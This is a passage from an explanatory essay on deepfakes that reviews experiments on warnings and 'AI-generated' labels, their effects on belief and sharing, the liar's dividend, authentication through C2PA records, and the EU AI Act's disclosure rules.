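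This seems irrational, since a fabricated confession is no evidence of a crime. But the whole scenario was fictional, and participants may have assumed that Carter was guilty in the story even though the confession was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Viewers would know more about a real politician and might dismiss the video more completely.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found much the same in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then saw a deepfake of a witness accusing a local politician. Viewers who had read a warning that the video was probably fake judged the politician less guilty than viewers who hadn't, but still guiltier than people who had only read about the accident. In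 the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and this information reduced the video's effect by only about half, compared with when there was no warning and the video introduced the witness as a respected doctor.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warning left participants without an explanation of who had caused the accident, so they relied on the accusation. If so, a warning should work better when it supplies an explanation. Under Petra's picture, a note saying that the hospital is open and that the senator has never tried to close it might be more effective than the words "AI-generated".

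Feelings may be harder to correct than beliefs. PsyPost describes a study in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the footage was real but didn't undo the damage. Most of the bad feeling had faded by the end of the week, though people outside an experiment may see new fakes before then. Petra wants her friends to detest the senator, so she may have a reason to share a deepfake even if she expects all of them to recognise it as fake.

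### What labels do to sharing

None of these experiments measured sharing. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) measured both belief and willingness to share in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. The post had either no label or one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

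Every label reduced belief, but the effect on sharing depended on the wording. In the first experiment, a label that only said the image was AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and willingness to share by 0.04, though the drop in sharing could be due to chance. Labels that called the image manipulated or said fact-checkers had reviewed it clearly reduced both. In the second experiment, the AI label lowered willingness to share by 0.07 standard deviations, which could also be due to chance. Labels saying the image could mislead people had weaker effects on sharing in that experiment, and many of these effects were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

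This is only weak evidence that people kept sharing images they had stopped believing, as the pessimistic argument implies. The AI label changed belief only slightly, so even people who care about truth would have changed their sharing only slightly. In the first experiment, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in sharing runs from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.08, so it includes a fall as large as the one in belief. A label that convinced nearly everyone would be a better test.

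The label's wording could also affect a sharer's reputation. "Misleading" might bother Petra more than "AI-generated" because it implies that the sharer is misleading people, whereas many harmless pictures are AI-generated. Wittenberg and colleagues didn't measure what viewers thought of the person who posted the image. They also note that some participants missed the label even when looking at a single post, and that platforms may need to combine labels with other measures, such as showing misleading posts to fewer people.

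Labels on written arguments seem to do even less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about four policies, including geoengineering and salaries for college athletes. According to *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026), the messages changed the views of over 1,500 Americans by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the label. This isn't necessarily a failure, because an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. But a photograph's value as evidence depends on a camera having recorded the event.

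For the same reason, labelling everything made or edited with AI can mislead people about true claims. If a newspaper illustrated an accurate report about the senator's record with an AI-generated picture, readers might take the label to mean that the report was false. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* raises this possibility. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and accurate ones less credible.

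Labels may also make unlabelled fakes seem genuine, a version of the implied truth effect. Suppose a label lowers belief in a fake by 10 percentage points, but seeing labels elsewhere raises belief in each unlabelled fake by 5 points. If the platform labels a fraction *c* of fakes, labelling reduces overall belief in fakes only if *c* is more than a third, so that 10*c* is greater than 5(1 − *c*). The platform could lower *f*, the rate of false alarms, by flagging only the most obvious fakes, but this would also lower *c*.

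### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Deepfakes can help dishonest people who never make one, because they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. For example, a senator who was filmed taking a bribe could say that AI had generated the video. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives the example of Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, who dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 as "fake photos".

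Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with over 15,000 American adults, who learned of real scandals involving four politicians. Most read a report, and the others watched a video. Some participants then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. One type of response created uncertainty by stressing how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents and urged supporters to unite against them.

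Both types of response to written reports increased support for the politician, including among people from the other party. They worked better than apologising or saying nothing, and at least as well as a simple denial. They mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents worked in one of the two video experiments. The false claims did not reduce general trust in the media, nor did they consistently reduce belief in the scandal. Some people apparently supported the politician more without becoming less convinced of the scandal.

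It is reassuring that false claims of fakery failed against video, but this may not last, because realistic fake videos have become easier to make since the results appeared in February 2024. Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment also suggests that such claims can weaken real video evidence. When a specific warning falsely described the real video as fake, the proportion of people who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. However, each group had fewer than 40 people, and in the third experiment the proportion fell only from 83.3 to 78.9 percent.

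General warnings about deepfakes may make people doubt genuine videos. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), people watched four genuine videos and one deepfake after reading that at least one was fake. Only 21.6 percent flagged only the deepfake, and nearly half flagged more than one video. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a general warning made people less sure of Carter's guilt even when the confession was real, and they recommend against such warnings.

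Detection can help more by authenticating real footage. If half of the videos that politicians dispute are fake, a video that passes the detector in the earlier example is 95 percent likely to be genuine. But that detector would flag one genuine video in 20, giving a guilty politician apparent proof of innocence. A C2PA record would be better evidence, because it could show which camera recorded the video and that nobody had altered it since. It would help only if the person filming had a suitable camera and the record survived. As long as most genuine footage has no such record, a missing record doesn't prove a video is fake, though politicians may still claim that it does.

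Authentication should work best on people who are unsure what happened. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain. Authentication may have little effect on supporters who accept that the scandal happened and still back the politician, just as Petra's friends might accept that her picture is fake and still approve of it.

### Legal duties to disclose

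Usually only the people who made an AI-generated picture know for certain that it is AI-generated, so one remedy is to require them to label it. Voluntary labeling would probably miss the worst cases, because people who want to deceive have the strongest reason to leave out the label.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, although a lighter disclosure is enough for obvious satire and fiction. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission later proposed giving suppliers of existing systems more time to add the markings.

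If Petra lived in Europe, the duty to disclose wouldn't apply to her, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The company whose tool she used would have to mark the picture, but her friends would benefit only if the mark survived, the platform detected it and displayed a label, and they noticed the label. A political party that made the same picture for a campaign would have to disclose that it was made with AI, but Petra could then crop out the notice and share the picture as her own.
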